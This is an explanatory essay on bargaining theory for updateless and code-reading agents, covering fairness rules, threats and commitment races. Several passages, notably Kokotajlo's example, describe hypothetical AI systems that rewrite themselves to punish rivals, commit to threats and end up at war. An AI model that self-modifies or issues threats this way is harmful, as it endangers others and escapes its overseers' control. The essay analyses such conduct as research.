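In the number-naming game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev, each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. A human plays against an updateless agent, knowing only that it predicts very well. She reasons that it will foresee her number and make the best reply, so she writes 9, and the agent writes 1.

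The agent's reply was not a mistake, since any other number would have earned it nothing. Nash equilibrium doesn't help it either, because every pair of numbers that adds up to 10 is an equilibrium, including 9 and 1 as well as 5 and 5. A player who asks for more gets nothing, and a player who asks for less gets less.

The human does well because she knows less. In the blackmail story, the researcher had read the agent's code, so the agent's policy of refusing kept her from deploying the virus. Here the human never looks at the code, so no policy the agent could choose would change her 9. Soares and Fallenstein call her position an "epistemic high ground". A player may seek the same advantage on purpose by binding itself to a demand before the other does, as the next section discusses.

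The agent does not have this trouble with a copy of itself. Both copies write the same number, and 5 is the highest number that earns them anything. If the proof-based agent from the earlier section considers the numbers in order from 0, it tries each one once in worlds 0 to 10, each time because of a false proof that writing that number earns 10. From world 11 on, it writes 5.

The human responded only to the agent's reputation. If she had heard that such agents refuse to settle for 1, she would have had no reason to write 9. So whether the agent should give in depends on whether its choice also determines what people expect of agents like it.

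### Provable cooperation needs a target

Barasz and colleagues doubted that two players could avoid this problem by proving things about each other. They noted that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining game, and that these programs do not help resolve it.

A FairBot for Slepnev's game shows why. It needs an outcome to aim at, such as 5 each. It then writes 5 if PA proves that the opponent writes 5, and otherwise writes 10, so that an opponent who asks for more than 0 gets nothing. Two such programs both write 5, by the same Löbian argument as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But another programmer could aim for 6, with a program that writes 6 if PA proves that the opponent writes 4, and otherwise writes 10. When the two programs meet, neither finds its proof, so both write 10 and earn 0. The programmers now have to choose compatible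 targets instead of compatible numbers, and both still earn 0 if they fail.

Accepting more splits doesn't necessarily help. Suppose both programs would accept either 6–4 or 4–6. Each first looks for a proof for the split that gives it 6, then for the other split, and writes 10 if neither proof exists.

| World | First program writes | Second program writes | Each earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
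| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 on | 10 | 10 | 0 |

At world 0 every proof search succeeds, so both programs ask for 6. At world 1 each program's opponent has asked for 6 at the only earlier world, so both ask for 4. By world 2 each opponent has asked for both 6 and 4 at earlier worlds, so PA cannot prove that it asks for either. The programs reach no deal, though both would have accepted either split. They would succeed if they tried the splits in the same order, but the order decides who gets 6, so they would have to bargain over that.

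### Modal agents in other games

*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends modal agents to any finite game by giving an agent one formula for each action, with exactly one formula true in any match. Some of the resulting games have no equilibrium. One example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ.

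A modal agent's move eventually stops changing as one goes up the chain of worlds. An opponent can play, at each world, whatever beats the agent's move at the world below, and so win at every world after the agent settles. For any finite set of modal agents, some modal agent defeats them all in this way, so even a player who picks agents at random will lose almost every time to some opponent. Since this is true of both players, no pair of choices is an equilibrium. If the agents themselves can randomise their moves, every finite game has an equilibrium.

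The same post describes a way to agree on an outcome without communicating. If a lone defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma earns 6 instead of 3, mutual cooperation still pays 2 each, but taking turns at being exploited would average 3 each. As in the game of fighting and relinquishing, players who randomise independently do worse, averaging about 2.33 each. In a program game, they can instead run a jointly controlled lottery, like that of Kalai and colleagues. Each player chooses at random between two programs, written so that the pairing determines who exploits whom.

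Such an arrangement can be an equilibrium, but only if there is no limit on the complexity of the agents in the players' mixtures. If one player's mixture had a most complex agent, that agent would have to exploit some agent in the other player's mixture. The other player could then replace the exploited agent with one that recognises the most complex agent and defects against it, but acts as before in every other match.

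*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* also gives a general recipe for reaching an outcome that every player prefers to a given equilibrium. Each agent plays its part in the better outcome if PA proves that all the others play theirs, and otherwise plays its equilibrium strategy. This works for any number of players, but someone has to pick the better outcome.

The conflict over that choice is sharper in Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. A driver who swerves alone loses a little status, but if neither swerves, both die. *Modal Chicken* describes an agent called CarefulBot, which is meant to swerve exactly when its opponent doesn't. One rule that fits this description is to drive straight if and only if PA proves that the opponent swerves. Under this rule, two CarefulBots both swerve. But against an opponent that never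 swerves, CarefulBot swerves and the opponent wins, just as the human does by writing 9. A more complicated program, AstuteBot, is supposed to drive straight against CarefulBot but swerve against a copy of itself or an opponent that never swerves. Its inventor wasn't confident in the proofs and said the whole post might be nonsense.

### Two bargaining solutions

Economists have proposed principles for choosing one outcome from many. They describe a bargaining problem by its feasible set, the set of payoffs the players could reach together, and its disagreement point, what each player gets if they fail to agree.

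John Nash's solution (1950) is the feasible point that maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs from the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are the payoffs from disagreement.

In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution. It is the best feasible point at which both players get the same fraction of their largest possible gains. A player's largest possible gain is the most it could gain from any agreement that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement.

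Payoffs in game theory have no common unit, so doubling all of one player's payoffs doesn't change the preferences they represent. It doesn't affect either solution, because it doubles every product and leaves every fraction the same. A rule that gives the players equal payoffs, however, could pick a different outcome after the doubling.

Suppose the feasible set is the region with corners (0,0), (0,10), (5,10) and (10,0), and the disagreement point is (0,0). Along the sloping edge from (5,10) to (10,0), player 2 gets 20 − 2u₁ when player 1 gets u₁.

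- **Nash.** The product on this edge is u₁(20 − 2u₁), which is largest at u₁ = 5. Along the top edge the product also rises until it reaches that corner. The solution is (5,10).
- **Kalai–Smorodinsky.** Each player could gain at most 10, so equal fractions mean equal payoffs. Setting u₁ = 20 − 2u₁ gives about (6.67, 6.67).

Player 1 prefers the second solution and player 2 prefers the first. If each insists on its payoff from the solution it prefers, player 1 demands 6.67 and player 2 demands 10. No feasible point meets both demands, so they get (0,0).

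Each player has a serious argument. Player 2 can point out that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on options that nobody would choose. If player 1 could no longer get more than 7, the split of 6.67 each would still be available, but the solution would move to about (5.83, 8.33) because player 1's largest possible gain had fallen. So player 2 could gain by destroying some of player 1's best options, even if neither player expected to use them.

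Player 1 can reply that Nash's solution sometimes gives a player less when its options improve. In the region with corners (0,0), (0,10), (7.5,7.5) and (10,0), both solutions give each player 7.5. If the region is enlarged to have corners (0,0), (0,10), (10,7) and (10,0), player 2 can get more than before for every positive payoff to player 1. Yet Nash's solution moves to (10,7), which lowers player 2's payoff from 7.5 to 7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player about 7.69.

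*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) argues that there may be no single rational way to act in such games, and that even arbitrarily capable agents might make incompatible demands because they start from different beliefs or take different shortcuts in reasoning. In one case from *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), two AI systems lock in demands for 50% and 70% of a resource, and each then carries out whatever it had planned to do if bargaining failed. Safe Pareto improvements, which a later section covers, reduce the harm from such failures. According to *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda*, they don't require the players to agree on what a fair deal is.

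### Accepting an unfair deal without rewarding it

An agent that accepts any deal better than disagreement gives opponents a reason to offer it almost nothing, but one that insists on its own idea of fairness gets nothing from anyone who honestly disagrees about what is fair. Yudkowsky (2013) looked for a position between these in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*.

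His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma played for four rounds by agents that know each other's code. In each round, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 2, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. If both cooperate throughout, each gets 12, and if both defect throughout, each gets 8. Suppose the opponent will cooperate in only three rounds, and only if the agent cooperates in all four. The agent would get 9 and the opponent 14.

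Suppose the fair deal gives two agents 12 each, and one of them is offered a deal that gives it 9. Accepting would be better for that agent than the 8 it gets without a deal, but then everyone who could read its code would offer it 9 instead of 12. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept an unfair deal only if the opponent does worse than it would under the fair one. The agent can therefore accept a deal that gives it 10 and its opponent 11, because the opponent would have got 12 from the fair deal.

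This leaves room for honest disagreement. If the opponent thinks that (11, 13) is fair, it can also accept (10, 11), for the same reason. Both players think the deal falls short of the fair outcome, but neither has rewarded the other for its view of what is fair. In practice, each player would hold a list of deals that get worse for both sides, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), and they would look for a deal on both lists. Yudkowsky added that the penalty has to take the opponent's other opportunities into account. Selling someone half as many goods at an unfairly low price doesn't penalise them if they can buy the other half next door on the same terms.

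The 2013 rule needs a suitable set of intermediate deals. Yudkowsky later found a version that works even when the agent can only accept or refuse. If the fair share is 5 out of 10 and the other player demands some larger amount d, the agent accepts with a probability just under 5/d. The other player then expects to get just under 5, so it would have done better to ask for 5.

| Demand | Probability of yielding (just under) | Demander expects (just under) | Agent expects (about) |
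|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Always yields | Exactly 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.14 |
| 8 | 63% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 |

Yudkowsky sets the probability of accepting a little further below 5/d for greedier demands, so that asking for more always earns less on average. An agent that refused every unfair demand would create much the same incentive but earn nothing in the last four rows.

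Against Slepnev's human, the agent would write 1 with probability just under 5/9. If she writes 9 regardless, it gets about 0.56 on average, when it could have had 1 for certain by always writing 1. The rule is therefore worth following only if enough people adjust their demands to it. Suppose a fraction s of the people the agent meets write 9 whatever it does, while the rest learn its rule and make the best reply, which is 5. Always writing 1 gets the agent 1 from everyone. Following the rule gets it 5(1 − s) + 0.56s on average, which is more than 1 as long as s is below 90%.

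The more an agent has to lose from failure, the more it loses on average by following the rule. In Chicken, suppose that each driver loses 100 in a crash, a lone swerver loses 1 while the other driver gains 5, and both get 0 if both swerve. If a coin decides who swerves, each driver gets 2 on average, which we can treat as the fair outcome. Against a driver who has committed to going straight, the agent should swerve with a probability p that keeps the other driver's average, 5p − 100(1 − p), just under 2, to discourage such commitments. This makes p about 97% and leaves the agent with about −3.8 on average, compared with −1 if it always swerves. If the agent lost 1,000 in a crash and the other driver still lost 100, p would stay the same and the agent's average would fall to about −29.5.

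The agent also needs to know how much the demander stands to gain. If it underestimates this, it will yield too often and the demander will gain by making the demand. The demander has to know the agent's rule in advance, because a single refusal doesn't show whether the agent chose at random or would always refuse. Programs that read each other's code can learn the rule more easily than people can.

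### When the players disagree about what is fair

Yudkowsky acknowledged that his rule takes an idea of fairness as given. In the earlier bargaining problem, player 1 considers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fair, while player 2 considers Nash's solution fair. The table shows what happens when one of them makes the demand and the other yields with the probability the rule prescribes.

| Procedure | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects |
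|---|---|---|
| Both insist | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 demands (5,10), and player 1 yields 2/3 of the time | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Player 1 demands (6.67, 6.67), and player 2 yields 3/4 of the time | 5 | 5 |
| Each gets what the other thinks it deserves | 5 | 6.67 |

On average, the demander always gets roughly what the other player thinks it deserves. For example, player 2 demands 10, but player 1 thinks player 2 deserves only 6.67, so player 1 yields two-thirds of the time.

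The last row follows a rule that Stuart Armstrong suggested in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. Each player gets the payoff that the other considers fair for it. Both players do at least as well as in either of the probabilistic rows. Neither player can gain by exaggerating what it deserves, because its stated opinion affects only the other player's payoff.

Another commenter saw this as the rule's weakness, because a player who loses nothing by lowering the other's payoff has no reason to be accurate. Even slight spite would lead it to choose the worst outcome for the other. It could also threaten to change its opinion unless the other gave it something. Under Yudkowsky's version, a player who claims too much also loses something, which keeps even a mildly spiteful player honest.

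Another argument for a penalty applies to a population in which most agents agree on what is fair but a few accept much worse terms. If an agent loses nothing by making inflated claims to the majority, every agent has a reason to inflate its claims to exploit the few. When two agents who do this meet, they lose most of what they could have gained by cooperating. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to outweigh what an agent could gain from exploiting the minority. Some commenters thought the penalty could shrink towards zero among agents that read and trust each other's code, and one described punishing unfairness as the "training wheels" of cooperation.

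Knowing more about the other side's position doesn't necessarily make players agree on what is fair. Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023) had people negotiate over several issues at once in a laboratory. More information made agreement more likely when there was little to gain, but it could backfire when there was a lot to gain, because people took more risks and their ideas of fairness conflicted. Programs written by people may inherit the same disagreements.

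*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turns Yudkowsky's idea into a general procedure for any number of players. Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. The procedure looks at the outcomes that all the fair sets share and picks one that no other shared outcome improves on for everyone. There is always at least one shared outcome if each player, whatever the others do, has some response that keeps the outcome in its fair set, and if these responses vary smoothly enough with the others' choices.

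In one example, each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma chooses a probability of cooperating. Each thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 2.1 and the other 1.8 with the payoffs used here. To discourage the other from holding out, each also requires that for every unit its own payoff falls short of 2.1, the other's fall at least 0.1 short of 1.8. If both get the same payoff u, this means u ≤ 1.8 − 0.1(2.1 − u), so u is at most about 1.77. Both then cooperate about 77% of the time and get about 1.77 each, instead of the 2 they would get by always cooperating.

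The procedure doesn't always determine how to divide the gain. Suppose one player is a CooperateBot that regards any outcome in which it cooperates as fair, and the other objects only to earning less than its opponent. Then every outcome from (2, 2) to (3, 0) in the other player's favour is best in the procedure's sense, and the choice among them is arbitrary.

### Threats that change the starting point

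Both bargaining solutions start from the disagreement point, so a player can gain by making disagreement worse for the other side. Suppose two players can divide 10 and both get 0 if they fail to agree. An equal split of the gain gives each of them 5. Now suppose player 2 threatens to start a fight if talks fail, which would leave player 1 with −6 and player 2 with −2. Their combined payoff from failure is then −8, so an agreement gains them 18. Splitting this equally gives player 1 −6 + 9 = 3 and player 2 −2 + 9 = 7. The threat gains player 2 an extra 2, even though carrying it out would leave player 2 with −2 instead of 0.

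The cooperative–competitive (CoCo) value, a solution from economics, gives this result because it assumes that each player chooses its threats to win the bargaining. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* proposes instead that the disagreement point should be an equilibrium of the situation after talks fail, in which each player does the best it can for itself. The players then split the gain equally. In the example, player 2 would rather have 0 than −2 after talks fail, so it would not fight, and each player gets 5.

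The argument for the change is that negotiations sometimes fail. A player that had committed to fight would then regret it, unless fighting was its best option anyway. The change therefore weakens threats that would hurt the player making them, but not threats that the player would want to carry out. For example, a strong army that would profit from an invasion still gets a better deal than a weak one.

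### Three players and a majority

Barasz and colleagues suspected that cooperation would be harder for coalitions than for pairs. Two agents that can read each other's source code can easily agree to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it is harder to imagine three agreeing on how to divide a prize that they lose unless a majority accepts the same division.

*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* analyses a case with three pirates and ten gold coins. Each pirate proposes a division. If at least two propose the same division, it takes effect. Otherwise the coins go overboard. Suppose the pirates are about to divide the coins 4, 3 and 3. Pirates 2 and 3 can agree on 5 each and leave pirate 1 with nothing. Pirate 1 can then offer 6 coins to pirate 2 and keep 4, which is better for both. Pirate 3, who now has nothing, can then offer pirate 1 an even split, and so on.

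No division ends this process. Any two pirates can seize all ten coins, so a division is safe only if every pair already holds ten between them. The totals for the three pairs would then add up to at least 30. But each pirate belongs to two pairs, so the totals add up to only 20. The game therefore has no strong Nash equilibrium, which is an equilibrium where no group can gain by changing its strategies together.

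In this game, every division can be the outcome of an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If all three pirates propose the same division, even one that gives everything to pirate 1, no pirate can change the outcome alone. But whatever the division, some group of pirates could do better by deviating together.

Access to source code doesn't change this, whether or not the agents randomise. Whatever programs the pirates submit, two of them could have submitted different programs that cooperate to rob the third. In Tennenholtz's folk theorem, all the other players punish one who deviates. Here the deviators are a majority, and the remaining pirate can't punish them.

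Accepting unfair deals with some probability also fails in this game, because it relies on the victim's power to refuse, and two pirates who agree on 5 each don't need the third one's consent. The guarantee in *Cooperative Oracles* has the same limit, because it requires every player to have a response that it regards as unexploited, whatever the others do. Once two pirates agree to take everything, the third gets 0 whatever it proposes, so the guarantee applies to a pirate only if it would regard getting 0 in that situation as fair.

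A unanimity rule would give every pirate a veto, so the probabilistic rule could work again, but deadlock would also become more likely. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) uses a model to explain how unanimity can cause wasteful delay. Before a round of bargaining, each player can declare the smallest share it will accept in return for its vote, and the declaration then has some chance of becoming binding. If three players each bind themselves to at least 40% of a prize, for instance, no division can satisfy all of them, but under majority rule two of them can still agree.

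Overconfidence can have a similar effect. Ali (2005), in *Waiting to settle*, models groups whose members disagree about how much bargaining power each has. If they are moderately optimistic about their own power, they agree at once, provided the game is long enough. If they are extremely optimistic, they may hold out through costly delays however long the game is. Ali finds that majority rule can then be more efficient than unanimity.

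## Commitment races

When two players can't agree on what is fair, one may try to settle the matter by moving first. In Slepnev's number-naming game, the human who wrote 9 got most of the money because nothing the agent did could change her number. A player can deliberately seek the same advantage by binding itself to a demand. If both players do this before hearing from each other, both can end up with nothing.

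### Throwing out the steering wheel

The game of Chicken shows the problem most simply. These are the payoffs from the previous section's example, with the row driver's first.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| **Go straight** | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve. The other driver has to choose between a payoff of −1 for swerving and −100 for crashing, so they swerve.

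Daniel Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) generalised this to any agent that chooses only by the expected consequences of its actions. Such an agent doesn't care how its options came about, so it gives in to a credible threat even if someone made the threat to get it to give in. It will also threaten others whenever it expects them to yield and not retaliate. Kokotajlo calls these agents both cowards and bullies. Among them, whoever commits first largely controls what the others do, so each wants to commit as early as possible.

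The danger is that the other driver may already have done the same thing unseen. Let q be the probability of that. A driver who throws out the wheel gets −100 with probability q, and otherwise gets 5. A driver who keeps it gets −1 with probability q, and otherwise perhaps 2, the average from tossing a coin to decide who swerves. Throwing out the wheel is better when

5(1 − q) − 100q > 2(1 − q) − q,

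which holds if q is below about 3%. If the driver thinks that the other will throw out its wheel next, waiting earns −1 either way, and the limit rises to almost 6%. Two drivers who each put q at 1% will both throw out their wheels and crash.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into war. Both would have done better to think longer before committing, but each gained an advantage over slower agents by stopping early. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game. The total prize grows while they continue, but each gains by ending it just before the other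 does.

Here, an agent moves second if its choice takes account of the other's choice, whichever of them chooses earlier in time. The agent in Slepnev's game moves second even if it predicts the human's 9 an hour before she writes it, because its own number depends on hers.

A commitment works only if the other side learns of it, so one commenter on the post suggested that drivers could wear blindfolds. If neither can see whether the other still has a steering wheel, neither has a reason to throw one out. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is much like a commitment. A driver who wears one will act on existing beliefs whatever the other does, and the other driver can see this and has to adjust.

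Kokotajlo also considered the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. People cannot bind themselves at will, but a program might do so by changing its own code. *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda*, from April 2026, describes how an AI system could also bind itself by deploying subagents that must follow instructions others can audit. Kokotajlo added that reputation may restrain powerful AI systems less than it restrains people, and that people do fight, especially where there is no government. He described his claims as strong but weakly held, and said he wasn't certain the problem was a big one.

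### Going updateless too soon

Choosing a whole policy in advance seemed to remove the need for separate commitments. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* presents updateless choice as a single "great commitment" that covers every case. In one of its examples, Parfit's Hitchhiker, a traveller is dying in the desert, and a near-perfect predictor will drive him to the city only if it predicts that he will pay 1,000 dollars on arrival. Once he arrives, he gains nothing by paying, but a traveller who was going to refuse would almost certainly have been left in the desert. Someone who has made the great commitment pays without having made the predictor a separate promise.

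The best policy is obvious in the desert because the traveller knows how the predictor works. When many agents are choosing policies, the best policy for each depends on what the others are like, which it has to judge from its beliefs at the time it fixes its policy. It does best to make demands and punish refusal if it believes that most others will yield, and to give in to any demands it believes others have already committed to. An updateless agent can therefore also be both a bully and a coward, and it chooses its responses to all these cases at once.

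An agent has to decide how long to think before it fixes its policy. No real agent sees everything that follows from its beliefs, so thinking longer about game theory and other programs should lead to a better policy. But the agent may also work out that an opponent has committed to demanding nine-tenths of the prize. If the opponent foresaw that the agent would work this out and yield, the agent's thinking made the demand worthwhile.

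A commenter objected that an updateless agent needn't hurry to make commitments, because when a situation arises it can ask what it would have committed to beforehand, with its present intelligence, and do that. Kokotajlo answered that this hypothetical is hard to specify. If the imagined earlier self knows too much of what the agent knows now, including that threats are common, it will plan to give in to them. If it knows too little, it will make commitments that look foolish in hindsight. Some years earlier, he had resolved to be updateless from then on, and he was glad he had been unable to bind himself to anything.

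A remark from a 2009 discussion, which resurfaced in the comments, suggests one thing that might slow a commitment race. An agent that reasons as the twins do in the Prisoner's Dilemma can't decide to think less than its opponents, because opponents that reason the same way will then think less too. It has to choose between everyone stopping early and everyone thinking for longer. This helps only to the extent that the agents reason alike.

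### Refusing to reward the first mover

Yudkowsky objected to this whole account in the comments on *The Commitment Races problem*. In his view, races occur only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet an opponent that appears committed. His rule of sometimes refusing unfair demands means that asking for more than a fair share earns no more on average, however early the demand comes. Nobody has a reason to race against an agent known to follow this rule, and the agent doesn't get locked into a war, because it has no wish to hurt the other side.

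He also offered a more general reason for optimism. He had developed an earlier theory related to functional decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other had to defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. He recommended being equally suspicious of the idea that whichever agent commits first must get 9 out of 10, especially when that idea favours the agent that thinks less.

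The philosopher Derek Parfit had reached a similar policy in 1984, though he judged it differently. He imagined people who can read each other's dispositions and who never act against their own interests. Such people benefit from becoming "threat-fulfillers", who always carry out their threats, and others can protect themselves by becoming "threat-ignorers", whom nobody gains by threatening. In his example, one person on an island has enslaved another by threatening to blow them both up. The slave frees himself by becoming a threat-ignorer. The other person later forgets about the change, repeats the threat to get a coconut, and kills them both when the slave refuses. Parfit held that it was rational for the slave to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it when the threat was repeated. Causal theorists say much the same about an agent that refuses to pay once the virus is live.

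Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. He wrote that he had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and that others who worked on it seemed to have got stuck at about the same place. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn that into a decision theory, even an informal one. He thought it equally plausible that agents will try to win the races by making the cleverest commitments they can as fast as they can, perhaps with some trading along the way. Yudkowsky agreed there was a basic structural issue he didn't know how to resolve. He said he had meant to describe properties that a solution must have and didn't claim to have derived one.

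Kokotajlo largely accepted Yudkowsky's account of what a rational agent would do, but worried that people might build agents that behave differently. Under standard decision theory and game theory, an agent makes the best reply to what others do, and this works well enough in many settings for an AI system to adopt it early. By the time the system can change its own decision procedure, it may already be in a commitment race. He suggested giving an agent a firm rule against letting itself be exploited, and having it put off thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to until it has found a good way to bargain. He also argued that bullying is worthwhile only if most of the agents a bully meets will give in. If many have defences against exploitation, the bully wastes resources and may unite the others against it.

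Anthony DiGiovanni, who has also studied bargaining between programs that read each other's code, doubted that a rule against exploitation would work reliably. Such a rule deters opponents who will adjust to it. But according to the argument for racing, a player that compromises to avoid conflict loses bargaining power, so those opponents have a reason not to adjust. They may have committed to 9 before learning anything about the agent's rule, because they expected to meet mostly agents that yield. Yudkowsky's rule refuses a demand of 9 nearly half the time, which then leaves both sides worse off. In the number-naming game, following his rule was better than always accepting 1 only if fewer than about 90% of the people the agent met wrote 9 whatever the agent's rule was. That share could be high if agents race to commit.

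Kokotajlo replied that such an agent isn't exploited, because the opponent gains nothing by hurting it, but he conceded that it may still suffer badly. They basically agreed on that. DiGiovanni also stressed that an opponent carrying out a commitment that leaves it worse off isn't necessarily stupid, because the commitment may have looked like a good bet when the opponent made it.

### Does better decision theory remove the problem?

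DiGiovanni also rejected Yudkowsky's comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma. The twins can cooperate because the game is symmetric, so they have an obvious outcome to aim for. In an asymmetric game, several outcomes can look fair. Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can submit a program that insists on a split barely better for the other side than mutual defection, like the one that gave the players 1.2 and 2.4. The players also have to choose their programs before they have common knowledge of each other's, which creates the race.

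Updateless reasoning would still help if the two agents' choices were so closely linked that whenever one demanded too much, the other did too. Each agent would then be choosing between both making fair demands and both making greedy ones. DiGiovanni sees no good reason to expect this link between agents that developed separately, and without it, an agent can't conclude that the other will match its restraint.

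In February 2024, Martín Soto argued that updatelessness leaves every agent with a trade-off. If an agent lets its action depend on what it learns about the others, it can respond well to them, but they can also manipulate it. If it ignores some of what it learns, it is protected from manipulation but may respond badly. Soto's central claim is that no rule resolves this trade-off for every agent, because the best choice depends on the agent's prior, the beliefs it starts with.

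The number-naming game shows how this can happen. Suppose some opponents are adapters, which read the agent's policy and make the best reply to it, and the rest are insisters, which always write 5. If a fraction a of opponents are adapters, always writing 9 earns 9a on average, and always writing 5 earns 5. So an agent that believes a is 60% will write 9, expecting 5.4, while one that believes a is 50% will write 5. When these two agents meet, both get nothing, although each chose the better of the two policies given its beliefs.

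The first agent might instead write 9 to adapters and 5 to insisters. If its opponents don't change, it expects 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 5 = 7.4. But adapters now have a reason to become insisters, since they would get 5 instead of 1. If the agent thinks more than five-sixths of them would switch, it expects less than the 5.4 it would get by always writing 9. It would then choose to ignore what it learns about its opponents and always write 9, even though this earns nothing from genuine insisters. Whether it should respond to the information therefore depends on its guess about how others would react.

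Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent learns freely rather than avoiding information, and reacts as its past self would have wanted, so knowledge can't harm it unless another agent specifically punishes it for knowing. Soto agreed with this description. His point was about how much the past self would want the later action to depend on the knowledge, and agents with different priors will answer that differently.

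They also disagreed over whether highly intelligent agents would end up bargaining in compatible ways. Soto pointed out that an opponent could use Yudkowsky's method in reverse, by checking what the agent considers fair and punishing the agent in proportion to how far this is from the opponent's own view. The agent's best reply would then be to adopt the opponent's view, and each side would be trying to shape the other's incentives. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently smart agents wouldn't reward attempts to be one step more sophisticated than the other player, and that he would refuse to change his behavior in response to an opponent who tried. Soto replied that the refusal also harms the agent that refuses. He considered the principle that nobody should gain from such attempts to be itself a notion of fairness, which other agents might not share.

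Soto thinks greater intelligence doesn't obviously help, because the task gets harder as the players become more capable. A Go program that improves will beat humans more easily, but not copies of itself. Smarter agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to take a little more than their share. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, is optimistic about artificial superintelligence (ASI) but describes the same failure, in which both sides commit to severe threats before looking at what the other has done, and then neither can back down.

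One of Soto's readers proposed an agent that is updateless about what it observes but updates on the results of its own calculations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and it could still cooperate in the sort of prediction problems that are likely to come up. Soto doubted that other agents would give up the chance to profit from its updating. The reader accepted that the agent would lose some potential value but preferred this to the confusion of being updateless about logic.

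### Agreeing on a procedure in advance

Another reply to Kokotajlo suggests that an agent could commit now to a bargaining procedure and leave the facts to be settled later. When the agent meets a bargaining partner, the two would agree on a shared model of the world, using their best beliefs at that time, and apply a rule such as the Nash solution to it. The commitment then doesn't depend on the agent's early ignorance of the world. The commenter who proposed this acknowledged that the agents still have to accept the same rules and the same ways of building a shared model.

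More flexible versions would allow for mistakes. One commenter suggested that an agent punish bullies but make an exception for ideas it hadn't considered. For example, an agent that had never heard of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution could recognise that someone might honestly think it fair. Another commenter suggested that agents make every commitment conditional on the information they had at the time, which would also give others a reason to correct the agents' mistakes.

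Kokotajlo thought this was important but not a solution, because the agent still has to choose its exceptions, which takes a long time. Meanwhile, it may realise that some type of agent will threaten it whatever it does. A cowardly agent will then make an exception for that type, giving those agents what they wanted. This creates pressure to finish the list of exceptions before learning too much, the same pressure that drove the original race.

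### Commitments that can come back

*Boomerang* proposes a protocol for some of these cases. Its main ingredient is a compulsory delay, during which commitments don't yet bind anyone. It works roughly as follows:

1. A player registers a commitment, which stays tentative until a fixed time, called the freeze time. Nobody can shorten this period, because players would then race to end it.
2. Before the freeze time, the player decides whether to keep the commitment or revert it. The decision can depend on what other participants have done.
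3. The player submits the decision in hashed form, meaning as a scrambled code that others can later check but can't read. It adds random text first, since otherwise anyone could hash both possible answers and see which one matched.
4. After the freeze time, the player reveals the decision. If it doesn't match the code, the mechanism rejects the commitment.

In Chicken, a driver who throws out the steering wheel gets one last chance to catch it when it comes back. The secrecy in step 3 matters because a driver who could prove early that it wouldn't catch the wheel would recreate the original race to commit first.

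The delay helps most when each side commits before hearing that the other has. Irrevocable commitments would then make a crash certain, but the delay lets both drivers learn that both have committed, and they play Chicken again over whether to revert. If they have no way to tell who should give way, this game has an equilibrium in which each goes straight with a probability of about 4.8%, so they crash about once in 430 games. They could avoid that risk by agreeing that whoever committed second should revert, but this would again reward committing early.

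The protocol's main weakness is that a commitment puts less pressure on the other side if it can still be taken back. A driver who could throw out a wheel for good, in plain view of an opponent who still has one, would win 5 at once. That driver has no reason to accept a delay, so the protocol needs either a way to make everyone use it or enough drivers who fear crossed commitments. A critic of *Boomerang* also objected that, unlike the standard problem, its example lets the players make side payments and has the second player commit only because news of the first commitment arrives too slowly.

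### Revising commitments after a new idea

Open-minded updatelessness, an idea from July 2023, tries to protect agents from commitments they made before they had thought of some important possibility. An open-minded agent doesn't change its policy when it learns which of the possibilities it already had in mind is real. But when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered, it asks what it would have believed at the start if it had been aware of it, and picks the policy that is best given those beliefs.

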